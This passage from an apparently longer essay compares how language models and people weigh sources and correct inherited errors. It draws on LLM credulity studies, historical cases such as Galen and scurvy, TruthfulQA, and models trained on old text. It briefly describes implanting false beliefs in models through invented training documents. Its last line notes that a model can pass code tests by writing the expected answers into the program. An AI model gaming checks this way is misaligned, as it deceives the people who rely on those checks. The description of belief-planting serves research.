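In the discussion, the same impossible figures made the source more persuasive. Pradhan and Goley measured the source's influence on a scale from 0, where the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources, to 1, where it matched the source in question. If the others average 82% and the source gives 49%, a model that answers 53.5% scores (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) ≈ 0.86. Adding valid statistics to a description of the method increased the source's influence, and adding impossible ones increased it about 74% as much.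 Sometimes a model wrote in its reasoning that the interval was suspiciously narrow but relied on the source anyway.

When a source described a technical-sounding method that made no sense for the subject, it influenced the models little more than a source that gave no method. But when the method was plausible, the models failed to check the numbers against it.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings make models more sceptical in general instead of improving their judgement, because a model that trusted impossible statistics less usually trusted valid ones less too. But their figures suggest that some models can tell the two apart when they know what to look for. With a checklist of exactly what to verify, the influence of the impossible statistics on GPT-5.4 fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while that of valid ones fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. Claude Opus 4.5 also discounted the impossible statistics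 about twice as much as the valid ones. However, a user who could write such a checklist would have little need for the model to find the error.

### Advice from a dog

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026), small open models answered multiple-choice questions, sometimes after reading that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular answer was right. The dog's opinion influenced the models about as much as the friend's, and the professor's only somewhat more.

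To measure how much influence a source should have, Guo and colleagues described advisers with a stated accuracy r on questions with four options. Suppose the adviser recommends B. If B is right, the chance of this is r. If another option is right, the adviser makes a mistake with probability 1 − r and picks B from the three wrong options a third of the time, so the chance is (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, the recommendation should multiply the odds of B by

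r / [(1 − r)/3] = 3r / (1 − r).

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | What the recommendation should do to the odds of B |
|---|---|
| 95% | Multiply them by 57 |
| 50% | Multiply them by 3 |
| 25% | Leave them unchanged |
| 5% | Divide them by about 6 |
| 0% | Reduce them to zero |

Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, the two models tested, moved towards the adviser's recommended answer on average even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 25% or 0%. An adviser who is right 25% of the time is guessing, and a model can rule out any answer recommended by an adviser who is always wrong. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds of the recommended answer by about 360, but it multiplied them by about 4 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma.

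The models also moved slightly towards answers from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The average change would raise a probability of 25% to about 34%. They moved away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, but they did not treat a malicious actor's recommendation as a reason to doubt an answer.

Training may explain part of this. Guo and colleagues trained a small artificial model to follow hints and rewarded it equally whether the source was informative or not. Afterwards it also followed the uninformative source. Chatbots might learn to do the same if people reward them for agreeing, but Guo and colleagues lacked the training records to test that. The language models they tested had only two to four billion weights, and larger ones may be less credulous.

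Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o expressed more confidence when supporting evidence came from an authoritative source than from an anonymous post, but that the better source did not always make their answers more accurate.

### Sources nobody can check

Some claims are hard to judge except by their source. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) compared how six models treat scientific and spiritual claims. One experiment used vague, profound-sounding statements that an earlier study had shown to people in 24 countries. Those people rated the statements more credible when they came from a scientist than from a spiritual leader, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. The models favoured the spiritual leader in ten of twelve comparisons. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the models mostly favoured the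 scientist. The models seemed to judge whether the speaker suited the subject, but two statements of each kind are too few to show how general this is.

Guan also tested whether a good record on one subject makes a speaker more credible on another. Two villagers forecast the level of a river for 20 weeks, and one was right 18 times and the other 10. Each then explained village events, such as a recurring fever, by a natural cause or by spirits. Five of the six models rated natural explanations 18 to 30 points out of 100 more credible when they came from the better forecaster. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points.

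The models already considered the spiritual explanations very unlikely, which left little room for any difference. But for four of the five models, the gap remained when Guan asked them to answer as residents of a village where spirits exist. This limit on trust is reasonable, because being right about rivers is weak evidence that someone is right about fevers, and even weaker evidence that they are right about ghosts. Children set similar limits in research that Guan reviews. They don't readily assume that a speaker who is expert in one subject is expert in another, though they do expect a speaker who is incompetent in one subject to be incompetent in others.

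### Children and models compared

Children and base models both judge sources mostly by comparing them with what other people say. But by the age of four, most children will also reject a claim they have seen to be false, even if it comes from a reliable speaker. A base model cannot make its own observations, so it has to rely on what other people wrote about theirs.

Children and language models also need to recognise sources for different reasons. When two teachers give a new object different names, a child has to choose which name to use, and trusting the wrong teacher leads to the wrong word. A base model can learn both names and predict each one in the contexts where it is used. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment suggests that some of what a model knows about sources also affects what it later learns, but nobody has shown how strong that effect is in ordinary pretraining.

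Children and language models can both notice a problem and still respond badly to it. Some children endorse a claim they have just disproved, and some models rely on a confidence interval they have just called suspicious. Four-year-olds give too much weight to a confident manner, and models do the same with precise numbers. Children grow out of some of these habits. Models vary so much, as GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B do, that a result for one is weak evidence about another.

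A person's distrust can also change how speakers behave. When a child stops believing a playmate's stories, the playmate has a reason to stop inventing them. A model in pretraining may learn to recognise writers' errors, but this doesn't make the writers more honest, so the model depends on the vigilance of the human readers they were writing for.

Finally, people can revise their trust in someone for years. A traveller who misses the last train because a taxi driver lied will remember it the next time a driver offers advice. A released model can use a source's record if it appears in the conversation, as in the experiments by Guan and by Zhang and colleagues. But the model's weights normally stay the same, so a source that misled it in one conversation can mislead it again in a later one, unless someone keeps the record and shows it to the model.

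## How long-lived false beliefs were corrected

People can revise their trust in a source, but this sometimes takes centuries. Doctors accepted some of Galen's mistakes about the human body for more than a thousand years. His followers kept repeating them even after European universities began dissecting human corpses, which gave them the contact with the world that Silver and Sutton call for.

### Galen's anatomy

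Galen, a Greek physician of the second century, learned anatomy mainly by dissecting animals. According to Hektoen International (2018), he considered monkeys the closest to people and pigs the next best, and seems to have used rhesus macaques most often because they were common and easy to handle. As a result, he thought people had some features that only animals have. He described a human breastbone made of seven bones, and a net of fine arteries at the base of the human brain, the *rete mirabile* ("marvellous net"), which sheep and oxen have but people don't. He thought this net refined a spirit in the blood into the spirit that controls thought and movement.

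Universities passed these descriptions on through lectures and handbooks. The anatomist Andreas Vesalius described the lectures in the preface to *On the Fabric of the Human Body* (1543), which Stanford University's *Andreas Vesalius (1514-1564)* reprints in translation. He thought a butcher could have taught the audience more. The professor sat in a high chair and recited from books, although he had never dissected anything, and the barber who did the cutting knew too little Latin to explain what he found.

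Vesalius could find no doctor who believed that anyone had ever caught Galen in even a small anatomical mistake. He also complained that later authors had taken everything worth reading in their books from Galen. Six handbooks that agreed therefore gave a student no more evidence than one.

Some people noticed that bodies did not match the books. Rath's *Charles Estienne* describes how two Paris anatomists reconciled the breastbone with Galen's count of seven bones. Jacques Dubois, known as Sylvius, admitted that it rarely had seven and usually had fewer, and concluded that the human body had degenerated since Galen's time. His pupil Charles Estienne correctly counted three, but suggested that Galen had reached seven by dividing each bone down the middle and adding the small tip at the bottom.

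Both men had looked carefully, but each kept his belief in Galen by changing another assumption, one about history and the other about how Galen counted. Observation alone could not correct them, because a reader loyal enough to Galen can reconcile almost any breastbone with his text.

### A hundred heads and a probe

The marvellous net was harder to disprove because the base of the brain has many small blood vessels. Parent (2019), in *Berengario da Carpi and the Renaissance of Brain Anatomy*, quotes Berengario, an anatomist at Bologna who dissected more than a hundred heads almost solely to look for it. He often saw and felt a tangle of vessels near the pituitary gland, but couldn't tell whether this was what Galen had meant.

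More heads of the same kind would not have helped him. Suppose a dissector would find such a tangle in nine heads out of ten whether or not Galen was right. Each tangle then multiplies the odds that Galen was right by 0.9/0.9, or 1, so even a hundred tangles would leave the odds unchanged.

Berengario then thought of a test that would distinguish the two cases. Galen had written that the arteries split into tiny branches just above the base of the skull and rejoined before reaching the brain. Berengario pushed a thin probe down one of the large arteries from above. A net would have blocked it, but the probe slid straight to the bone. If a net would stop the probe 95% of the time and a plain artery would let it through 95% of the time, the probe passing through once divides the odds that Galen was right by 19, and twice divides them by 361, provided the dissector doesn't make the same mistake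 both times.

Berengario had plenty of contact with the facts in the first hundred heads, but he learned more from the probe because he had worked out beforehand what he would see if the belief were true and what he would see if it were false.

Berengario published his result in 1521. Rath says he was afraid to accuse Galen of an error, but in the longer passage that Parent translates, he concludes that Galen imagined the net and never saw it. Berengario kept the rest of Galen's theory and only moved the refining of the spirit to other blood vessels.

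He also failed to persuade many colleagues. Vesalius himself drew both the net and a seven-part breastbone in 1538. He later admitted that he had used the heads of sheep or oxen to show the net at public lectures, so his audience learned something false about human anatomy from seeing a real net.

By 1543 Vesalius had rejected both features and counted more than 200 errors in Galen's anatomy. He argued that apes had misled Galen, who had never dissected a fresh human corpse. Estienne, without naming Galen, likewise pointed out that a monkey's breastbone does have seven bones. This explanation was much better than Sylvius's because it predicted that Galen would be wrong wherever monkeys and other animals differ from people, whereas the degeneration Sylvius proposed could have altered any part of the body in any way.

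Even so, a demonstration could not persuade someone who refused to accept it as evidence. During dissections at Bologna in 1540, Vesalius argued with the professor Matthaeus Curtius about a vein that supplies the lower ribs, according to notes taken by a student, Baldasar Heseler. Vesalius pointed to the vein in two bodies and said Galen had been wrong about its position. Curtius replied that they must not abandon Galen, that he was no anatomist, and that other veins might also supply the ribs. When Vesalius asked to see them, Curtius asked whether Vesalius meant to deny the ducts of nature.

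### Counting patients after bloodletting

The two men cared about the vein because they disagreed about where to bleed a patient with pleurisy. Neither doubted that bleeding helped. Doctors had bled patients with lung disease since antiquity, and unlike the professors, many of them watched the results at the bedside.

Doctors who bled their patients often saw encouraging results. An 1836 review of the work of the French physician Pierre Louis, *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, suggests that bleeding kept its reputation for so long because it quickly relieved breathlessness. In one of Louis's cases, doctors took 25 ounces of blood from a young man who had just developed pneumonia. He felt much better, and the next day many visitors to the ward thought he was cured. But the disease kept spreading through his lung until its fifth day.

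Doctors took both recovery and continued illness as evidence that bleeding worked. The reviewer recalls that British doctors believed a large enough bleeding could stop an inflammation at once. If the patient was still ill, they concluded that they had taken too little blood and opened the vein again.

Many patients would have recovered without treatment. In the nineteenth-century *Abstract of the Proceedings of the Buffalo Medical Association*, one American doctor accepted that recoveries don't show that a treatment works when the disease tends to get better anyway. But he refused to apply this principle to bleeding for severe pneumonia, because he didn't think anyone had shown that such patients tended to recover on their own. To find out, doctors would have had to leave some of these patients unbled.

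Louis instead compared pneumonia patients in his hospital records, grouping them by the day doctors first bled them. He published the results in book form in 1835, and the epidemiologist Alfredo Morabia describes them in the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*.

| | First bleeding on days 1 to 4 | First bleeding on days 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 41 | 36 |
| Deaths | 18 (44%) | 9 (25%) |
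| Average age | 41 | 38 |
| Average length of illness among survivors | 17 days | 20 days |

If bleeding could stop pneumonia, patients bled early should have done much better than those bled later. The survivors in the early group recovered three days sooner, but the group's death rate was higher, a result Louis called "startling and apparently absurd".

The comparison had serious weaknesses:

- Doctors bled everyone in both groups, so the figures compare early bleeding with late bleeding, and neither with no bleeding.
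- The early group had nearly twice as many patients over fifty, who were more likely to die of pneumonia.
- A patient had to survive until at least the fifth day to enter the late group.
- The groups were small. Morabia gives a p-value of 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time if the timing made no difference.

The third problem can make late bleeding look safer than early bleeding even if neither has any effect. Suppose that in every 50 patients, five die by the fourth day and ten die later, whether or not they are bled. If doctors bleed 50 patients on the first day, 15 of them die, or 30%. If doctors plan to bleed another 50 on the fifth day, five die before they can be bled, and ten of the remaining 45 die, or 22%. Louis knew of this danger and compared how ill the two groups were, but found no difference.

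Later counts show how easily such figures can mislead. Wunderlich's *On Bloodletting in Pneumonia* (1857) reports that in a Leipzig hospital, three of 47 patients treated by bleeding died (6.4%), compared with 13 of 76 who lost no blood at all (17.1%). The bled patients may have survived more often because they were stronger to begin with. The Roman writer Celsus had advised bleeding pneumonia patients only if they were strong enough, and doctors who followed that advice would have had fewer deaths among the patients they bled even if bleeding was useless or mildly harmful.

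Age could have the same effect. The French doctor Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud reported that only about one in eight of his patients died after he bled them heavily and repeatedly. In a nineteenth-century review, *Practical Treatise on Pneumonia, Considered as It Occurs at Different Ages*, his critic Grisolle points out that the patients' average age was barely 33, and that scarcely one in seven patients in their thirties died under ordinary treatment.

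No single study ended bloodletting. Louis still recommended it in severe cases, and Morabia finds his influence hard to assess, partly because the most extreme theory of bleeding was already losing support. According to the James Lind Library, the eminent physician William Osler still recommended bleeding for pneumonia in 1892. Louis's contribution was to compare the outcomes of similar patients whom doctors had treated differently. Experience with individual patients can't replace this comparison, because a doctor who bleeds a patient never sees how that patient would have fared without it.

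### How sailors lost a cure for scurvy

The cure for scurvy was much easier to see. Scurvy is caused by a lack of vitamin C. It makes the gums swell, reopens old wounds and eventually kills. *Vitamin C and Its Role in Periodontal Diseases* recounts that Vasco da Gama's crew bought oranges from traders in April 1498 and that, according to the ship's record, all the sick had recovered six days later. In 1735 a military doctor recommended sauerkraut and orange juice, according to the German review *Scurvy*.

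But crews in port also got rest, clean water and fresh meat, so a recovery there could have had many causes. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind separated some of them on board HMS *Salisbury*. He divided twelve sick sailors into six pairs, kept them on the same basic diet and gave each pair a different remedy, such as cider, vinegar or seawater. The two men given oranges and lemons recovered best.

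The trial was small, with twelve men and only two per remedy. Twelve men can form 66 different pairs, so if none of the remedies worked, the chance that the two men who ate citrus would recover best was 1 in 66. The chance that the two best recoveries would be in men given the same remedy, whichever it was, was 6 in 66, or about 9%. The result was therefore fairly strong evidence for someone who already suspected citrus, but weaker evidence for someone with no view.

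The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice widely in the 1790s. An 1845 review, *Observations on Scurvy, Especially with Reference to Its Pathological Anatomy*, reported that scurvy had practically disappeared from the navy since 1795 or 1796, though it was still common on merchant ships.

The navy had a rule that worked but no correct explanation, like the cooks who made cassava safe without knowing about slow poisoning. Doctors proposed several explanations. Anderson reports in *On the Recent Differences of Opinion as to the Cause of Scurvy* (1847) that Robert Christison found milk could cure scurvy and attributed this to casein, a milk protein, but two other doctors produced cases in which milk had not prevented it. In *Scurvy: Its Cause* (1864), the army surgeon W. S. Oliver blamed a lack of protein in general, but admitted he had done no research to test the idea.

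Others blamed salt for scurvy. An 1868 news item, *Items*, reports that a researcher in St Petersburg injected salt water under the skin of frogs and produced dark blotches like those of scurvy. The experiment showed that salt can cause blotches, but not that it caused the sailors' blotches. Experiments on frogs or dogs could also hide the real cause, because these animals make their own vitamin C and don't get scurvy from a diet that would give it to a sailor.

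From the 1860s the navy replaced its Mediterranean lemons with limes from the West Indies. People often used the two names interchangeably, and both juices were sour, but the lime juice contained much less vitamin C. Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened most voyages. Sailors usually reached fresh food before they could get scurvy, so the crews who drank lime juice would have stayed healthy without it.

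Polar expeditions spent months without fresh fruit or vegetables, and some developed scurvy even though they had lime juice. Some doctors concluded that the juice had never been the cure, and that scurvy was poisoning from tainted preserved meat. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (2024) describes how scurvy was again a main concern as Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition prepared to leave in 1901.

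The new theory was a reasonable reading of what explorers saw. The table compares it with two others.

| Observation | Does a missing substance predict it? | Does too much salt? | Does tainted food? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who live on old salted meat fall ill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They recover when they eat fresh meat instead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They recover when they add lemon juice to the same food | Yes | No | No |
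| Guinea pigs fall ill on plain grain | Yes | No | No |

Explorers mostly made the first two observations, which fit all three theories. The third would have helped, but they had replaced lemon juice with a juice too weak to provide it. (A supporter of the tainted-food theory could also have said that lemon juice was an antidote.)

The older belief persisted. A 1900 editorial, *The Lime-Juice Ration*, calls lime juice's role in helping to eradicate scurvy a long-standing "article of medical faith", and quotes a standard textbook that still recommended fresh fruit and vegetables. But believers had no good explanation for why crews who took their lime juice got scurvy, because they didn't know that the juice had changed.

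The fourth observation came from two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, in 1907. They found that guinea pigs fed on grain or bread developed scurvy. Fresh cabbage or lemon juice prevented or cured it, and drying or boiling these foods weakened the effect. The researchers were lucky in their choice of animal, since guinea pigs, like people, can't make their own vitamin C. Their result also explained why armies and Arctic explorers got scurvy after living on food preserved by long heating or drying, a pattern that *The Prevention of Scurvy* (1918) describes.

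Galen wrongly assumed that animals were like people in certain ways. Holst and Frølich succeeded because guinea pigs happen to get scurvy from a poor diet, as people do, and because the two researchers could feed some animals differently from others and repeat the test.

### A forgery that a reader exposed

The Donation of Constantine was a forged decree that no experiment could have exposed. In it, the fourth-century emperor Constantine supposedly gave Pope Sylvester authority over Rome, Italy and the western provinces after the pope had baptised him and cured his leprosy. Someone forged it in the eighth century, probably in the pope's writing office. Collections of church law made it widely known, at least ten popes cited it, and almost everyone accepted it from the ninth century to the fifteenth.

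Nobody in those centuries could observe what Constantine had done. They had only texts and a few objects, such as coins and inscriptions. The Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla nevertheless proved the document false in 1440. His argument, which Christopher Coleman translated in 1922 as *The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine*, relies on comparisons of several kinds:

- The decree mentions the emperor's "satraps", a Persian title. Valla had never read of a satrap in a Roman council, and Roman coins and inscriptions credited decrees to the Senate and people.
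- It lists Constantinople among the chief seats of the church. The decree's supposed date was a few days after Constantine's baptism, when the city did not yet exist under that name. A later passage even has the emperor planning to build it.
- It describes the imperial diadem as a crown of gold and jewels, while Valla understood a diadem to be a band of cloth.
- Its Latin contains words and constructions that he thought no secretary of Constantine's would have used.

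The contradiction about Constantinople is the most damaging, because a reader can find it by comparing two passages of the same document. The argument from language depends on the many other texts that Constantine's contemporaries left, which the forger had not written and could not change. To deceive Valla, the forger would have had to know fourth-century Latin as well as Valla did.

Valla had a motive for finding fault, because he worked for King Alfonso of Aragon, who was in conflict with the pope over territory in Italy. But readers could look up the passages themselves instead of trusting him. Curtius's defence of Galen, by contrast, relied on Galen's authority on the point in dispute.

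Later scholars used the same method to trace the document's origin. Some of its unusual words, including those for a banner and for the Senate, match papal documents of the 750s and 760s, and one passage closely resembles a letter that Pope Paul I wrote in 757. The document's origin in the papal writing office explained why it contained these particular mistakes, just as Galen's use of monkeys explained his.

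Texts alone were therefore enough to correct this error, but the error was about a text. The anachronisms prove that Constantine didn't issue the decree, but no reader of the medical books of 1500 could have found out how many bones a breastbone has by comparing their Latin. The texts Valla relied on were also evidence about the world, because people who lived in the Roman Empire had written them.

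Valla's proof that the Donation of Constantine was a forgery spread slowly. Nobody printed his treatise until 1517, when supporters of church reform took it up. Raphael's assistants still painted the Donation on a wall of the Vatican in the early 1520s.

### Errors and corrections that left no trace

These four cases are a biased sample of human error. People know about them because somebody eventually found the mistake. Historians will usually have classed a false belief as knowledge if it has survived until now. Mistakes corrected within a week are also missing, because few left a record. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate what share of inherited beliefs is false, or how long a typical error lasts.

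Even if these cases are not typical, they support the narrower conclusion that acting in the world and seeing what follows, as Sutton recommends, does not automatically give a learner a test that can correct its inherited beliefs. An observation that is equally likely whether a belief is true or false is not evidence for or against that belief, however many times people make the observation. In anatomy, medicine and seafaring, people kept making such observations for decades or centuries.

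Histories of famous corrections also tend to credit one person. Nicholas of Cusa had attacked the Donation about seven years before Valla, and in Coleman's judgement argued part of the case better than Valla did. A correct answer can exist in writing for a long time without reaching the people who need it. Galen had also described pores through which blood seeped across the wall of the heart. The physician Ibn al-Nafis rejected them in the thirteenth century and correctly proposed that the blood goes through the lungs, as *From mummies to internal mammaries* (2026) recounts. More than two centuries later, Leonardo da Vinci, who dissected human bodies himself, still drew the pores, according to *Milestones in Understanding Pulmonary Circulation*.

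Some corrections may have been lost completely. Vesalius noted that Galen had named more than twenty earlier authors on anatomy, and that none of the writing of many of them survived. Some ancient doctors had dissected human bodies, and Vesalius thought Galen had criticised them unfairly. A student in 1500 could read Galen's criticisms without being able to read the books he was criticising.

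## What text-trained models do with inherited errors, and what testing adds

A student who learned anatomy from the handbooks of 1500 learned their errors, such as the marvellous net, along with everything they had right. Language models have picked up popular misconceptions in much the same way. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested the models of the day on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a superstition or a common mistake. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 replied only, "You smash a mirror." The largest version, 500 times the size, replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

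### Popular falsehoods

Lin and colleagues classified an answer as truthful if it contained no false statement, so "No comment" counted as truthful. They therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

| | Largest GPT-3, with instructions that encouraged truthful answers | A person |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 58% | 94% |
| Truthful and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

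The person could use the internet, while the model had only what it had learned in training, so part of the gap comes from the person's ability to look things up. Lin and colleagues had also dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so it would have done better on ordinary questions.

The largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Lin and colleagues expected this, because a larger model is better at predicting what people write, including common falsehoods, such as the superstition about mirrors, that a small model may never have learned.

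The researchers also tested other explanations for why larger models were less truthful. Larger models also did worse when they had to choose between written answers, which suggests that small models hadn't seemed more truthful only because their answers were vague. When the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, which suggests that the form of the questions hadn't confused them. GPT-Neo/J also showed the trend, although nobody had used it to select the questions.

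The trend did not last. In 2023, Meta reported that about 33% of answers from its smallest Llama 2 base model were both truthful and informative, compared with about 50% from the largest. Further training as a chatbot raised the largest model's score to 64%. These figures aren't strictly comparable with GPT-3's 21%, because Meta first showed its models some example answers, which Lin and colleagues suspected would inflate scores. OpenAI reported the same year that GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and that most of the improvement came from training on human feedback.

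One likely reason for the reversal is that larger models are better at recognising context. People write stories in which broken mirrors bring bad luck, but they also write articles explaining why the superstition is false, and a capable model can work out which kind of text a factual question belongs to. The test has also become less informative because its questions and answers are now on the web, where later models can learn them.

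### Invented facts

Popular misconceptions have had centuries to spread through the text. Researchers can also plant a new falsehood and see how firmly it takes hold. *Believe It or Not*, the study that trained models on invented documents, judged the depth of a model's belief in three ways:

- whether the model used the false claim in related tasks, including estimates several steps removed from it
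- whether it kept to the claim when someone challenged it or told it to think harder
- whether its internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for things it had learned normally.

Suppose the documents claim that Australia has moved its parliament to Sydney. A model that has only memorised the sentence will repeat it when asked, but one that has absorbed the claim will also tell a lobbyist to rent an office in Sydney and defend the advice.

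Training on such documents often produced beliefs that passed these tests, whereas stating the claim in the prompt did not. But beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were easy to dislodge, and the model's internal activity for them differed from its activity for genuine knowledge. This fits the idea that facts support one another. A model's training text contains a great deal that conflicts with a false law of gravity but almost nothing that conflicts with a false date for a minor treaty.

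The study also found that models believed the false claim considerably more when the documents were more consistent with one another and stated it more directly. Making the documents look realistic mattered much less, and the models took little account of which people or institutions were making the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the belief on some tests. Models in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment had learned to absorb more from a source with a good record, but in this study the source had a small effect compared with consistency and repetition. A student in 1500 with six handbooks that all copied Galen would likewise have seen the same claims repeated consistently.

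### Models of the past

Researchers have trained models only on old text to find out how a model handles an error that a whole society shares. Asking a modern model to pretend it is 1900 isn't enough because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest of these models, which has 13 billion weights. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, for which the team restricted even the later chatbot training to vocabulary from historical documents. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and also describes Ranke-4B, a set of models whose training text ends in different years.

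| Model | Training text ends | Tokens of training text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 22 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | between 1913 and 1946 | 80 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 260 billion |

Keeping later knowledge out of a model trained on old text is difficult. A scanned Victorian novel may come with a modern introduction, or a library may have recorded the wrong date for a book. An early version of talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and could name New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-weight version had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers, and admit that this shaped talkie's behaviour in ways that don't belong to 1930.

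A model trained on old text has obvious gaps in its knowledge, but it can still go beyond its training text. Levine and colleagues showed versions of talkie a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, one version correctly wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were about this simple.

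Researchers have studied these models' errors most closely in physics. According to nineteenth-century theory, light is a wave, so brighter light should knock electrons out of a metal with more energy. In the photoelectric effect, brighter light instead releases more electrons, and only light of a higher frequency gives them more energy. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light delivers its energy in separate packets.

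The independent researcher Michael Hla gave GPT-1900 observations of this kind to see whether it could reason beyond the old physics. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a report in *Nature* on the project, which Hla called Machina Mirabilis. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea, but it didn't develop the suggestion. It usually failed, producing plausible period language without working out how the phenomena were connected.

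Hla also used reinforcement learning to try to teach the model to reason from such contradictions. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports that one version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and mentions a later version that did better. This kind of score is hard to interpret, because a model can learn from the rewards which answers a modern examiner prefers. Hla's model also received the crucial observations in the prompt, so it did not have to detect on its own that something was wrong.

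### Rediscovering relativity

Patel, who defends text as a starting point, has said that a model trained on everything written up to 1900 would probably not come up with relativity. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar experiment as a test of general intelligence. According to 张, he suggested training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, calls this the Einstein Test. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, instead gives the cutoff as 1901 and the goal as Einstein's papers of 1905.

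A current model's ability to explain relativity is no evidence that it could have discovered the theory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a model with 20 billion weights on pairs of competing explanations, asking which one reinterpreted the phenomenon. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when the descriptions used the real names, but only 48% of the time, about the rate of guessing, when the researchers disguised them. On quasicrystals, its score fell from 100% to 50%. On relativity, it stayed at 100% even in disguise, because the model could recognise the formula.

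Einstein had very little data to work from, but some of it was in print. Astronomers had found that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) General relativity predicts an extra movement, in radians per orbit, of

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)],

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, and 415 × 0.1035 ≈ 43.

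Einstein made this calculation in November 1915 using other people's measurements. A model with the same text could in principle make the same check, although the hard part was thinking of the theory.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes deducing consequences from premises, generalising from many examples, and inventing an explanation when examples are scarce. Zahavy argues that language models are good at generalising and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are structurally incapable of inventing the premises that deduction starts from. Zahavy suggests that they would need a simulation of the physical world, which could do for them what imagining an observer in a lift did for Einstein.

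Learning from the world's data doesn't guarantee the right premises either. 张 describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but even with accurate observations it produced a different and incorrect law of gravity for each system.

Hla's failures are weak evidence for Zahavy's claim because GPT-1900 learned from only 22 billion tokens, about 1/700 of what Llama 3.1 405B received. A modern model trained on so little text would be poor at physics too. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of pre-1931 text, which would allow a fairer test. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) points out that if models could rediscover old theories but still produced no comparable new ones, the obstacle might be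 that the remaining laws of physics are too complicated or too hard to test.

### Human games and self-play

Researchers have used Go to compare learning from human examples with learning from results. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves that strong human players made in about 30 million positions. It then played against versions of itself and learned from who won. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

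AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of the second game, shows how learning from human games interacted with learning from self-play. From the human games, the program estimated that a person would choose that move only about one time in 10,000. A program that only predicted human moves would almost never have played it, but AlphaGo did because its search and its experience of self-play indicated that the move would help it win.

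In 2017 David Silver and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, which was given the rules but no human games. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences of moves and later replaced some of them with others.

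In Go, human examples were useful but unnecessary, and predicting human moves more accurately did not mean playing better. But Go is unusually easy to learn from scratch, because even a random player wins some games and so gets rewards from the start. A model that produces random words will almost never prove a theorem, so starting from human text matters more in mathematics.

### Rewarding answers that can be checked

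Developers now train language models on results as well, in subjects where a program can check the answer. A typical round of this training has four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, such as eight solutions to an equation.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the code that the model has written.
3. Each attempt receives a score relative to the group's average. If two of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right ones score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
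4. The training program changes the weights to make the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

This handles common mistakes differently from pretraining. If 70% of writers make the same algebraic slip, pretraining rewards the model for making it 70% of the time. Here the slip never earns a reward, however common it is. But if all eight attempts are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. Success at algebra also gives the model no direct evidence about mirrors or Australia's capital. A careless check can even introduce new errors, since a model can pass five tests of a program by writing the five expected answers into the code.

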